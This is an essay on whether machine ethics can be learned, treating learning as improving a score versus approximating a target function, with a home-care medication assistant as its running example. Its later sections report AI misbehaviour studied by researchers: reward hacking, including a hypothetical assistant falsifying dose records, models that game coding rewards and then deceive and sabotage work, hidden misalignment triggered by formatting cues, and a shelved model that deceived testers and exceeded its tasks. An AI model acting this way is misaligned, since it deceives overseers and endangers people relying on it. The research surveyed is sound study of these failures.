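# Whether moral behaviour can be learned: improving at a task and approximating a function

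## The question and the ideas it rests on

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave ethically or reason about right and wrong. It lies between computer science and moral philosophy. *Automating Moral Reasoning* (Slavkovik, 2022), a tutorial for students of artificial intelligence, dates the problem to about 2006 and treats moral reasoning as another cognitive task that might be automated. When engineers cannot write down the rules for a task, they usually have the machine learn it. The question here is whether a machine can learn moral behaviour in that way.

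Whether moral behaviour can be learned depends largely on what "learn" means. In the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's standard textbook definition, a system learns when its performance at a task improves with experience (learning as improvement). In another sense, a system learns when it uses examples to find a function whose outputs are close to those of a target function (learning as approximation). Here the target function takes situations to actions or to moral verdicts, which are judgements that an act is right, wrong, permissible or required. Both descriptions often fit the same machine, but they require different things of morality. Improvement needs a performance measure, a score by which some behaviour counts as better than other behaviour. Approximation needs a mapping from situations to correct answers that is definite enough for examples to reveal it.

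Suppose a software assistant reminds a patient who lives alone to take her medicines and records whether she does. One evening she refuses a dose. The assistant can accept the refusal, remind her again later, or tell her doctor. Skipping the dose may be harmless or dangerous, depending on the drug. She may have a good reason, or she may be confused. She also has a claim to decide what goes into her body and, up to a point, who hears about it. One more reminder would bother her little, but a fifth would be badgering. In Scientific American in 2010, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson described a similar real system, a robot that they had given an ethical principle for deciding how often to remind a patient to take a medication.

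### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

People can mean very different things when they call a machine "ethical". The usual classification comes from the philosopher James Moor, who sets it out in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner get to appointments on time, and so do the robot jockeys that reduced the exploitation of children in Qatar's camel races. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, typically safety or security, built into its design. Moor's examples are the cash machine that must pay out the right amount and the cockpit alarm that warns pilots when they are near the ground.

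Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and reasonably resolve conflicts between principles. Full ethical agents can also do this, but they have consciousness, free will and intentionality (roughly, thoughts that are about something) as well. Normal adult humans are the model for full ethical agents.

In the home-care case, a plain pill alarm is an ethical impact agent. If its makers add a fixed instruction to call the doctor after two missed doses of a heart drug, it becomes an implicit ethical agent. An assistant that weighed the danger of a particular missed dose against the particular patient's wishes would be an explicit ethical agent. Moor recommends that the field aim for explicit agents because they are sophisticated enough to be important but not so sophisticated that they might never exist. Moor writes that such agents act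 "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". Moor leaves open how they would acquire their ethics. A programmer might write it in, or a neural network might learn it through training.

Trained systems fit this scheme badly. Moor credits implicit agents with a kind of virtue that comes from their hardware or programming, and expressly not from habit. A trained system gets its dispositions from something much more like habit, and it may contain no ethical principle that anyone could point to, so it is hard to classify as implicit or explicit. In an earlier version of the essay, Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor says that an explicit agent will have general principles "or at least act as if it had" them, and that the difference between implicit and explicit may in some cases be one of degree. The 2009 version omits both qualifications, perhaps because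 the magazine wanted a shorter text, but they are worth keeping for learned systems.

### Programming morality and teaching it

Moor's scheme describes what a finished machine is like, while *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) classifies ways of building one. In a top-down approach, the designers start with a moral theory or a set of rules and make the machine follow it. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns its morality from examples or experience, much as a young child learns what is socially acceptable without being taught a theory. Hybrid approaches combine the two.

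Top-down design is attractive because people can check the result. Slavkovik points out that the designers know what to compare the machine's choices with, and can sometimes prove formally that it keeps to its specification. But somebody has to choose the moral theory, and every major theory has known cases in which it gives no satisfactory answer. An explicit agent would also have to understand its situation and predict the effects of its actions, which are both hard problems. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) add in *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field, that systems built on formal logic require people to encode all the relevant information by hand, and that there are few complete implementations for real-life situations. Whoever writes rules for the home-care assistant has to decide in advance whether "not now, dear" counts as a refusal, when a refusal is informed, and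 how much harm is serious.

Bottom-up work starts from the observation that people mostly make moral decisions without a theory. Its advocates need not choose one, and the machine does not stop at cases a theory fails to cover. But the machine may learn something that nobody recognises as moral. Slavkovik's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was supposed to learn conversation from Twitter users. Microsoft withdrew it after it "learned" to post offensive tweets. The machine's choices are also harder to check, because there is no theory to compare them with, and two agents may decide differently only because they interpret the situation differently.

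Researchers use the labels "bottom-up" and "hybrid" differently. Slavkovik classifies symbolic learning, in which a program extracts explicit logical rules from examples, as bottom-up. Zhong and colleagues classify one of its main techniques, inductive logic programming, as hybrid, though they admit that such classifications are partly subjective.

### How machines learn

In supervised learning, people supply examples, each with a label giving the right answer. An algorithm then adjusts a program until its answers match the labels well. People hope the program will also answer well on new cases. For the home-care assistant, the examples might be several thousand past refusals, each labelled with the response an experienced nurse thought right.

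In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of being given the correct answers. *The Virtuous Machine* (Berberich and Diepold, 2018) explains that the agent chooses an action based on what it knows about the current state of its environment. The action changes that state and produces a reward, in practice a number, which the agent uses to improve its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The assistant would try both reminding and not reminding patients, preferably simulated ones first, and receive rewards for outcomes such as doses taken and complaints avoided. By choosing the reward, the assistant's designers determine what it learns to do.

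A neural network is a kind of program that either method can train. It consists of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes on an output. Training changes the weights. "Deep learning" means training networks with many layers.

Supervised learning and reinforcement learning can each involve both senses of learning. A supervised learner also improves at the task of agreeing with the labels, and a reinforcement learner often uses a neural network to approximate the function that picks its actions.

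### Where the two senses come from

Slavkovik's slides for the tutorial end with three short answers under the heading "Why so little machine learning": researchers had so far used symbolic learning, reinforcement learning requires simulations, and supervised learning requires labelled examples. The written tutorial adds that reliable examples of right and wrong are not readily available. Creating them is expensive, and who gets to supply them is a moral question. Reinforcement learning raises the same question, since somebody must still specify the objective. Slavkovik wrote in 2022 that machine ethics made virtually no use of deep learning because it lacked examples. The one possible exception was Delphi, a question-answering system that Jiang and colleagues had trained to judge the morality of actions, though it was intended for use by people, not other machines.

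That picture is now dated. In a table in their 2025 survey, Zhong and colleagues list four works under supervised learning and six under reinforcement learning. They say the rise of machine learning has made reasoning by comparison with stored cases, a staple of early machine ethics, outdated. But thirty-two of the works in the table are top-down. They do not aim to be exhaustive, and they treat AI alignment, the effort to make systems act in line with human intentions and values, as a neighbouring field that overlaps with their own.

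Two sentences in Slavkovik's tutorial also come close to the two senses of learning. Building an explicit ethical agent bottom-up requires working out how to make an agent that "learns to behave morally". To build an implicit one, the agent must learn "to identify moral choices correctly" from examples of right and wrong. The first sounds like improving at a task and the second like approximating a function. But Slavkovik is distinguishing two kinds of agent, not two meanings of "learning". Explicit agents use their own autonomy to make moral choices, while a human governs the moral choices of implicit agents. The slides draw a different distinction, in which the implicit agent learns to reason correctly according to a moral theory and the explicit agent learns how to follow one. So the passage is suggestive, but it is weak evidence for the two senses.

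Berberich and Diepold present learning as improvement much more plainly, defining machine learning as a machine getting better at a task through experience. They compare this with Aristotle's account of virtue as something people acquire by practice. Virtue ethics, the family of moral theories that puts the agent's character before rules or consequences, seems to them the natural fit for machine learning because learning is already central to it. They conclude that a machine based on virtue ethics appears possible if one equates performance at the task with virtuous action.

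Most of the argument depends on that "if", because nobody can equate the two without some way of scoring virtue. Berberich and Diepold suggest that a moral reward could come from other people's reactions, from the machine's reflection on its own past actions, and from watching moral exemplars. Each of these sources already contains a moral judgement. Other people's disapproval is a good guide only when they are right, and somebody has to pick the exemplars. Berberich and Diepold grant that the system is a hybrid of top-down and bottom-up once the source of the reward is taken into account.

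More recently, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, object that many reward-based systems reduce diverse moral considerations to a single score, which can hide the trade-offs between them and encourage the system to maximise the score instead of what it stands for. For example, an assistant rewarded for doses of medication taken might learn to nag. They also oppose a return to rules, which they think work poorly when situations are ambiguous or conditions change, and don't cultivate lasting habits. They propose that agents learn from imperfect exemplars, with conflicting values kept as separate objectives.

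The idea of learning as approximation comes from descriptions of supervised learning. Zhong and colleagues describe supervised learning as using labelled examples to infer functions, which then make the decisions, and say that it tends to suit classifying cases as ethically acceptable or unacceptable. Popular accounts of neural networks use the same idea. Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* describes deep learning as a statistical technique that uses simplified "neurons" to approximate the dynamics in large collections of data. Neither description refers to habit or character.

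The two strands meet in machine ethics. Stenseke's *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) reports that several machine ethicists have combined virtue ethics with connectionism, which models the mind with neural networks, because virtue ethics emphasises development and learning. A machine would then acquire good habits by adjusting the weights of a function. The contrast between improvement and approximation therefore combines what several authors say about learning, and it separates two questions one can ask about a single system.

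### Verdicts, conduct and reasons

The question also leaves open whether the machine is supposed to learn to give correct verdicts, to behave well, or to behave well for good reasons.

Suppose the home-care assistant receives written descriptions of refusals and names the right response every time. It has learned to give verdicts, but in the patient's kitchen it must also notice that she has refused, remember that she complained about yesterday's reminders, and choose when to respond. Slavkovik observes that most computational agents are given this awareness of the situation as data, often along with the available options. A system with a perfect record on written cases could still fail in the kitchen because it mistook a mumbled "later" for a refusal. Conversely, an assistant might handle one patient's medicines impeccably and be unable to judge any other case.

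Good reasons are harder to identify. Suppose two assistants both tell the doctor about a missed drug exactly when they should. The first does so because missing that drug is dangerous, and the second because the dangerous drugs came in blue boxes in the records it learned from. They would behave identically until the pharmacy changed its packaging. Both show moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs for whatever reason, but only the first could have moral competence, which requires producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate.

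Researchers differ in which of these they aim for. Allen, Smit and Wallach say a principal goal of the discipline is to design agents that act "as if" they were moral agents, and they note that different strategies call for different criteria of success. Berberich and Diepold decline to discuss whether a machine has true morality or only simulates it. They are content to call a machine moral for all practical purposes if the people who deal with it cannot tell its moral behaviour from a human's.

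Moor wants more than that, because an explicit agent has to act from ethics. Moor doubts that it would need consciousness, since a chess program plays well without any. To judge a robot's competence, Moor would compare its decisions with those of humans or, better, ask the robot to justify them, because humans often disagree about the decisions. But a machine can learn to produce justifications from examples, as it can any other output. An assistant trained on enough human argument could argue persuasively for telling the doctor even if its decision depended only on the colour of the box.

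## Learning as getting better at a task

### Mitchell's definition

Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning* defines learning as improvement at a task through experience, as judged by a performance measure. In one of its examples, a program learns the task of playing draughts, the measure is the percentage of games it wins, and the experience is practice against itself. A program that plays better because an engineer rewrote it has not learned under this definition, since the improvement did not come from experience.

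In draughts the rules settle who has won, so nobody argues about the measure. The home-care assistant also has a task, responding to patients who refuse a dose, and it gets experience every evening, but its designers have to supply the measure. Suppose that over several months the assistant begins to remind patients more often. At first they took 80 of every 100 doses and made 5 complaints. Now they take 95 and make 40. The designers award one point per dose and subtract something for each complaint, but they disagree about how much.

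| | Doses taken | Complaints | Score at 0.2 points per complaint | Score at 0.5 points per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80 | 5 | 79 | 77.5 |
| Now | 95 | 40 | 87 | 75 |

Patients took 15 more doses and made 35 more complaints. With a dose worth one point, the assistant's score has risen only if each complaint deducts less than 15/35 of a point, or about 0.43. If the deduction is 0.2 points, the assistant has learned, but if it is 0.5, the same behaviour means the assistant has got worse with practice. The designers can't work out the right deduction by collecting more records of doses and complaints. It depends on how much badgering one more dose justifies, which is a moral question they have to answer before the assistant can start learning.

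Both scores also count a missed vitamin pill the same as a missed heart drug, and a complaint about noise the same as a complaint about a breach of confidentiality. The designers could add more weights, or let patients and nurses set them, but they would then have to decide whom to ask and what to do when the answers differ.

The assistant can still learn things its designers may not know, such as which reminders work, at what hour and in what tone. But it is learning how to raise the score, and whether a higher score means better treatment of patients depends on the measure the designers chose.

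### How rewards change behaviour

In reinforcement learning, the machine receives its score bit by bit, as rewards for its actions. *From computational ethics to morality* (Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho, 2023) describes the usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The machine looks for the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

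For the assistant, a state might record which drug the patient has refused, how many reminders she has had tonight, and whether she complained yesterday. The actions are to accept the refusal, to remind her in an hour, or to call the doctor. In Q-learning, a common method, the assistant keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each action it corrects the estimate:

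new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (best Q in the next state) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the assistant has just received, γ is the discount factor, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience can move the estimate. Suppose the assistant's estimate for "remind her in an hour" is 0.5, and she takes the pill but complains, so the reward is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Suppose also that the best estimate in the next state is 0.4, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The experience was worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.16, which is 0.66 more than the assistant expected. It raises its estimate by a tenth of that, to 0.566, and becomes a little more likely to choose that action next time. It must also sometimes try an action that looks worse, or it would never discover that its estimates were wrong.

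A table of estimates becomes unmanageable when there are too many states, so a neural network often replaces it. Other methods skip the estimates and adjust the policy directly, making actions more probable when they lead to more reward than expected. Developers of language models often use one such method, proximal policy optimisation, which limits how much the policy can change in one update.

Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho use theorems about this model to argue for objective ethics. If the states and actions are finite and the rewards are bounded, some fixed policy is optimal. Q-learning will also find the true values, provided the learner keeps trying every action in every state forever and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. They conclude that every fully specified ethical problem has an ethical policy, meaning the optimal one given the reward, and that people could learn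 it by trial and error. Moral disagreement between cultures would then come from different reward functions. They argue that if the reward were human survival, there would be an objectively best policy for everyone.

But the theorems hold for any bounded reward. If the designers got a sign wrong and rewarded complaints, there would still be an optimal policy, and the assistant could learn to be very good at provoking complaints. An optimal policy is ethical only if the reward is right, and no theorem about learning can show that it is. Choosing survival as the reward does not help much, because people would still have to argue about whether survival is all that matters.

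The condition about trying everything is also awkward, because the assistant would have to ignore some dangerous refusals to learn how bad it is to ignore them. Berberich and Diepold point out that morally extreme situations are so rare that a machine learning in the real world would need a very long time to master them, and that staging them would be questionable. They think realistic simulation may be the best option, with limits on what the machine may try if it learns among people. However, a simulated patient may not behave like a real one.

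### The comparison with virtue

Berberich and Diepold's comparison with Aristotle starts from practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. Aristotle thought that young people lack it because it requires knowledge of particular cases, which comes only with experience. Berberich and Diepold infer that a machine cannot have practical wisdom until it has learned from realistic data. To conclude that such learning leads to virtue, they must also equate performance at the task with virtuous action.

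That premise could be a stipulation that whatever scores well counts as virtuous. The conclusion then follows, but the assistant that earns 87 points by nagging is virtuous by definition. The premise could also be a claim that the score tracks virtue. That would be worth knowing, but someone would have to show it separately for each score, and the comparison with Aristotle doesn't help with that. Berberich and Diepold themselves call the exact specification of the reward the major challenge. They want it to reflect *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's term for a life that goes well as a whole, and they reject pleasure and pain as substitutes.

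Their example of an old woman boarding a full bus shows another difficulty. It is easy to decide to give her a seat but hard to look up and notice her, and they think many real moral situations are like this. A performance measure covers only what somebody thought to score. If the home-care patient refuses her pills because her hands now shake too much to open the box, an assistant whose measure covers only doses and complaints has no reason to notice the shaking. Aristotle also cared about why people act, which a score for behaviour does not measure.

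Berberich and Diepold propose that the machine work out the reward from good people's behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes someone, infers which reward that person is most probably pursuing, and then trains on that reward. They consider using accounts of historical exemplars, such as Plutarch's, but judge them too few and too remote from modern life. They suggest instead collecting records of how ordinary people act in standard situations. These people would be imperfect, but would probably behave better than usual because they knew they were being recorded.

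Inferring the reward from behaviour avoids having to write it down, but behaviour is often compatible with more than one reward. A nurse who seldom rings the doctor at night may respect her patients' privacy, or she may be afraid of the doctor. A machine could copy her perfectly for months and still have the wrong reward. The comparison with getting better at a task still supports a more modest claim, that moral conduct is partly a skill, depends on the details of cases, and can improve with practice.

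### Experiments with moral rewards

Most researchers who apply reinforcement learning to machine ethics put the ethics into the reward. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, searched seven databases and got 605 hits. They report keeping 62 papers in one place and 48 in another. In their table, 22 works modify the reward function and 8 modify the policy. Most of the papers did not state their ethical assumptions explicitly. Only four works used virtue ethics, although it is supposedly well suited to learning.

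Research teams also seldom shared test settings. They generally compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethics, so their results provide little evidence about which approach is better. Some of the tests had hardly any moral content. Two papers used a "vegan" version of the video game Pac-Man, in which eating ghosts counted as unethical, and another involved a robot chef learning to cook what its owner likes. An agent that eats fewer ghosts with practice satisfies Mitchell's definition, but it is harder to believe that it has learned anything about right and wrong.

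*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game with a more recognisable moral problem. Each of two players either cooperates or defects. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the iterated version, they play repeatedly and can respond to each other's earlier moves.

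The player was Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model with about two billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Tennant and colleagues called the moves "action1" and "action2" and never mentioned the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the model could not simply recall what it had read about the game. In the main experiments it played for 1,000 training episodes against an opponent that copied its previous move. They tried four rewards:

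- the model's own points;
- a penalty of 3 for defecting against an opponent who had just cooperated, and otherwise nothing (a "deontological" reward, after theories that judge acts by duties and norms);
- both players' points added together (a "utilitarian" reward, after the theory that one should maximise total welfare);
- the model's own points combined with the deontological penalty.

If the opponent has just cooperated and cooperates again, defecting earns a selfish model 4 instead of 3. Defecting earns −3 instead of 0 under the deontological reward, 4 instead of 6 under the utilitarian reward, and 1 instead of 3 under the combined reward.

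By the chosen measures, the models clearly got better at the task, learning the behaviour their rewards favoured. The selfish model learned to defect. The deontological model avoided defecting against a cooperator nearly 100% of the time, and also learned to cooperate generally, though its reward did not require it. The utilitarian model reached mutual cooperation. Models trained with the combined reward cooperated and defected about equally often but still avoided defecting against a cooperator.

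To find out what the models had learned, Tennant and colleagues had them play four other games, with new names for the moves. The deontological model kept to its norm almost perfectly. The utilitarian model essentially always cooperated, even in a game where mutual defection gives each player 4 points and mutual cooperation only 1, so a utilitarian should want both players to defect. During training on the Prisoner's Dilemma, "always cooperate" and "maximise the total" had earned the same reward, so training did not favour one over the other.

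Other checks showed limits to what the models had learned. When the researchers kept the names "action1" and "action2" but swapped their meanings, the selfish model looked very moral and the morally trained ones looked worse, because the models kept choosing the same words. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect. In an everyday version with no points, where the options were to clean the house with a flatmate or wait for the flatmate to do it alone, the choices were closer to random but still leaned in the trained direction. So the models had learned something that carried over to similar games, along with habits tied to particular words and positions.

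Transfer can go further than this. In *Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 conference paper, researchers trained a language model with moral rewards on purely numerical games and then tested it in unrelated interactive settings. Harmful actions fell by up to 35%, but only after training on public goods games, in which several players decide how much to contribute to a common pot. Training on games of reciprocity between pairs did not have this effect. The complexity of the game also had to suit the model's ability. A designer would have had trouble predicting which games would work.

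The same procedure can teach rival moral theories. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) trained separate copies of one small language model towards utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. They used dilemmas on which the theories disagree, such as whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. They trained on 119 dilemmas and tested on 50. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, had labelled the option each theory favours. A copy received 3 points for choosing its theory's option, lost 1 for choosing the other, and lost 3 if its answer was unclear.

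An and Du's scores for the three theories always add up to 1, so they show the model's relative preference, not the share of answers it got right. The utilitarian copy's score for utilitarianism rose from 0.207 to 0.964, and the deontological copy's score for deontology rose from 0.207 to 0.657. Training towards virtue ethics brought no gain over the original model's 0.586. These are the best scores reached at any point in training, which makes the method look more effective than it was. The deontological copy got worse after the halfway point. Still, changing which answers earned points was enough to turn the same model into something close to a utilitarian or into a passable deontologist. Both copies improved at their task, even though they cannot both be right about these dilemmas.

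Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, found that two moral measures moved in opposite directions. Singh trained larger Gemma models on the Prisoner's Dilemma. One version gave the models moral rewards for their actions, as in Tennant and colleagues' work, and another rewarded the quality of their moral reasoning, as judged by a different language model. The models then answered 200 questions about whether acts were wrong or excuses reasonable, and chose what to do in 30 stories. The story score measures harm, deception and similar behaviour, so lower is better.

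In the 27-billion-parameter model, the story score improved from 0.048 to 0.035 with rewards for actions and to 0.032 with rewards for reasoning. Accuracy on the questions fell from 78% to 66.5% in both cases. A model trained only on its own game points stayed at 77.5%, so the moral rewards probably caused the drop. In the 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 81% to about 83%, but the story score got worse. The differences on the stories are small, and a single research group decided how ethical each option was. But if the differences are real, the larger model got better at morality according to one test and worse according to the other, which is the same problem as in the home-care example.

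### Training on feedback

Game designers can write down a payoff for every move, but nobody can do that for every conversation with a chatbot. Developers of language models therefore get much of their reward from judgements about the answers. The model has first learned to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people then compare different answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

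1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The probability that A is preferred is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A's score is one point higher. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for differing too much from the original model, because otherwise the language model can lose abilities such as writing coherent sentences. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons, without a reward model.

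The comparisons can also come from an AI system. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, people write a list of principles and a language model judges which of two answers fits them better. *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) places such methods on a scale from programmed to learned morality. It puts human feedback near the learned end, because nobody states a principle, and Constitutional AI nearer the middle.

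Here the moral content comes from the people who compare the answers or write the principles. If they compared replies to the home-care patient and consistently preferred the gentler one, the model would learn to be gentle, even when the drug was urgent. In their 2025 paper, Tennant and colleagues reasonably object that these people may not be representative, that their preferences are inconsistent, and that the resulting values are never explicit enough to inspect. But people can often recognise a considerate answer without being able to define consideration, and the same researchers acknowledged in 2023 that learned methods can pick up preferences that are hard to formalise. Feedback also combines the two senses of learning, because the reward model approximates people's preferences and the language model gets better at producing answers that the reward model scores highly.

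### Gaming the reward

A learner may raise its score in ways its designers never wanted, which is called reward hacking. Berberich and Diepold explain that this happens because developers' moral intentions exist only informally, so developers reward features that roughly correlate with them. The home-care assistant's designers want patients to take their medicine, but they reward doses that the assistant records as taken. If it could record a dose without checking, it could report 100 doses out of 100 without bothering anyone. It would then earn 100 points however the designers weighted complaints, compared with the 87 it earned by nagging.

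Moral rewards can fail like this too. An and Du also rewarded their models for using words associated with the target theory, at 0.3 points per word up to a maximum of 2. They set the maximum so that these words could not make up for a wrong choice: a wrong choice with the full bonus earns 1 point, while a right choice with no bonus earns 3. Singh describes a two-billion-parameter model that learned to produce moral language without acting on it. The language model acting as judge gave almost the same score to everything, so the rewards hardly favoured better behaviour. Scores varied more with larger models. Even then, Singh warns, a model could score well by giving long answers, hedging or naming ethical theories, and nobody had checked the judge's scores against human moral judgements.

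Sometimes the reward openly conflicts with morality. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, described in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), was built for such cases. It consists of 134 text-based games with labels for deception, killing and the pursuit of power, so researchers can measure how much wrongdoing accompanies a high score. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language models in repeated games with an explicit moral context. The models often failed to act morally, particularly when doing so lowered their payoff.

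Learning to game the reward on one kind of task may lead a model to misbehave in other ways. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a language model that had learned to game the rewards for programming tasks also began to deceive people and sabotage work, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

Supervised training can produce a similar spread. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) builds on work in which researchers trained language models on examples of insecure code given to users without warning. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. One interpretation is that such narrow training changes the general character that the model presents. The comparison with habit looks stronger here than it did for virtue, because practice at one kind of misconduct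 does seem to affect conduct elsewhere.

Developers have not solved the wider problem of models that get better at tasks while behaving worse. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model should have been a major improvement at handling tasks without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and went beyond its assigned tasks. The case is weak evidence about reward hacking in particular, because models can become deceptive for many reasons, but it does show that a leading company judged a model more capable and still not safe enough to release.

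### Better rewards and changed instructions

Tennant and colleagues tested whether replacing a bad reward with a better one could correct a model's behaviour. They rewarded models for their own game points for 500 episodes, until the models had learned to defect, and then switched to a moral reward for another 500. The models partly unlearned the selfish strategy. They did not become as cooperative during training as models given moral rewards from the start, but the two groups played similarly in later tests.

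That is encouraging, although good behaviour in a test may not mean that the old behaviour has gone. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models then passed the standard tests, but they misbehaved again when the researchers told them to format their answers like computer code. Similarly, an assistant that had stopped falsifying records in the clinic's tests might start again in a home where the forms looked like the ones on which it had learned to falsify them.

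Mixing good examples with the bad ones from the beginning had much the same effect. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were harmless conversation, the language models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave almost no bad answers to the standard questions. But when they were told to format their answers like code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were bad. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting model answered normally when someone was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were bad when someone was bored on a fishing trip.

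A less obvious remedy, called "inoculation prompting", leaves the reward alone and changes the instructions during training. Developers tell the model that the undesirable behaviour is acceptable, for instance that it may game the tests on programming tasks. The idea is that cheating with permission does not train the model to disobey, so it should not become dishonest in general. Anthropic has used the technique to train its commercial models.

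In three sets of experiments, Dubiński and colleagues found that the permission prevented general misconduct on the standard questions but then acted as a trigger for it. Harmless instructions with a similar form also triggered misconduct, as did instructions with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the models trained on answers they had written themselves or on examples that included the reasoning behind an answer. These were small, artificial experiments with supervised examples, so the rates may differ in reinforcement learning. Training on a model's own answers is closer to reinforcement learning, which is some reason to expect less hidden misconduct there than in the worst results.

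## Learning as approximating a function

### The target and the candidates

The function that a learner tries to approximate gives each input exactly one output. Suppose the home-care assistant has to decide only whether to tell the doctor about a refused dose. Its designers describe each refusal by 20 yes/no features, such as whether missing the drug is dangerous, whether the patient seems confused and whether she has asked for privacy. That allows 2^20 = 1,048,576 descriptions. The target function, f, gives the correct verdict for each of them. Philosophers disagree about whether morality has such a function, but using the mathematics requires assuming that it does.

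The assistant is not given f, so it picks a function h from its hypothesis class H, the set of functions its designers allow it to choose from. H might contain every conjunction, which is a rule that requires some features to be present and others to be absent, and ignores the rest. An example is "tell the doctor if the drug is dangerous and she has not asked for privacy". H might instead contain every function that a particular neural network can compute with different weights.

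The true error of h is the probability that it gives the wrong verdict on a new refusal:

true error of h = P[h(x) ≠ f(x)]

Here x is a refusal picked at random, with each kind as likely as it is in the assistant's work. Nobody can calculate this probability directly, because it depends on refusals that have not happened yet. The designers can calculate the training error, which is the share of the labelled examples that h gets wrong. Zhao explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that algorithms usually minimise an error on the examples, and theorists ask when this also makes the true error small.

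### Fitting the examples

Take a network with a single unit and only two of the features. It computes a score s and turns it into a probability that the right verdict is "tell the doctor":

s = w₁ × dangerous + w₂ × confused + b

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

Each feature is 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. Training adjusts the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b. In gradient descent, the usual method, the program changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error on the examples. For this unit and a common measure of error, the rule is

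new weight = old weight + α × (label − probability) × feature

The label is 1 for "tell" and 0 for "don't tell", α is the learning rate, and b changes as if its feature were always 1. Suppose the weights and b start at 0, α is 1, and the nurse labels two refusals by patients who are not confused. The nurse would tell the doctor about the first patient, who refused a dangerous drug, but not about the second, who refused a harmless one.

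| | w₁ | w₂ | b | Probability of "tell", dangerous drug | Probability of "tell", harmless drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After the first example | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| After the second example | 0.5 | 0 | −0.12 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

After the first example the unit leans towards telling the doctor about everything, but by the second it has begun to separate the two cases. Larger networks learn in much the same way, but the program must also work out how much each weight in the earlier layers contributed to the error. The designers then test the network on labelled refusals left out of training, because a network can get all the training examples right by memorising them.

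The rule also explains how an assistant could come to depend on the colour of a box. If every dangerous drug in the examples came in a blue box, and no other drug did, the features "dangerous" and "blue" would always have the same value. Their weights would change by the same amount at every step, so the examples could not lead the network to rely more on one feature than the other.

Zhao lists three conditions for a trained network to be useful. The hypothesis class has to contain a good function, training has to find it, and the function has to work on new cases.

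### Universal approximation

Neural networks easily meet the first condition. According to the universal approximation theorem, for any continuous target g on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any margin ε above zero, there is a network h such that

|h(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every input x in the set

One layer of units between the input and the output is enough if the layer can be as large as necessary and its units apply a continuous function that is not a polynomial.

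Zhao gives a simple construction for a single input. Suppose the urgency of telling the doctor depends on the hours since the missed dose, runs from 0 to 1, and never changes by more than 0.1 in an hour. A unit that switches on at a certain hour adds a step to the output, and a row of such units makes a staircase that follows the curve. Steps at most half an hour apart keep the staircase within 0.05 of the curve, so 48 of them cover a day. (These units jump from off to on, but steep continuous units work nearly as well.) The number of pieces grows quickly with more inputs. An equally fine grid over five inputs has 48^5 cells, or about 255 million. Barron's theorem avoids the grid for functions with a suitable structure, because the squared error of a network with k units then shrinks in proportion to 1/k. A designer who relied on the theorem would have to argue that the moral target has that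 structure.

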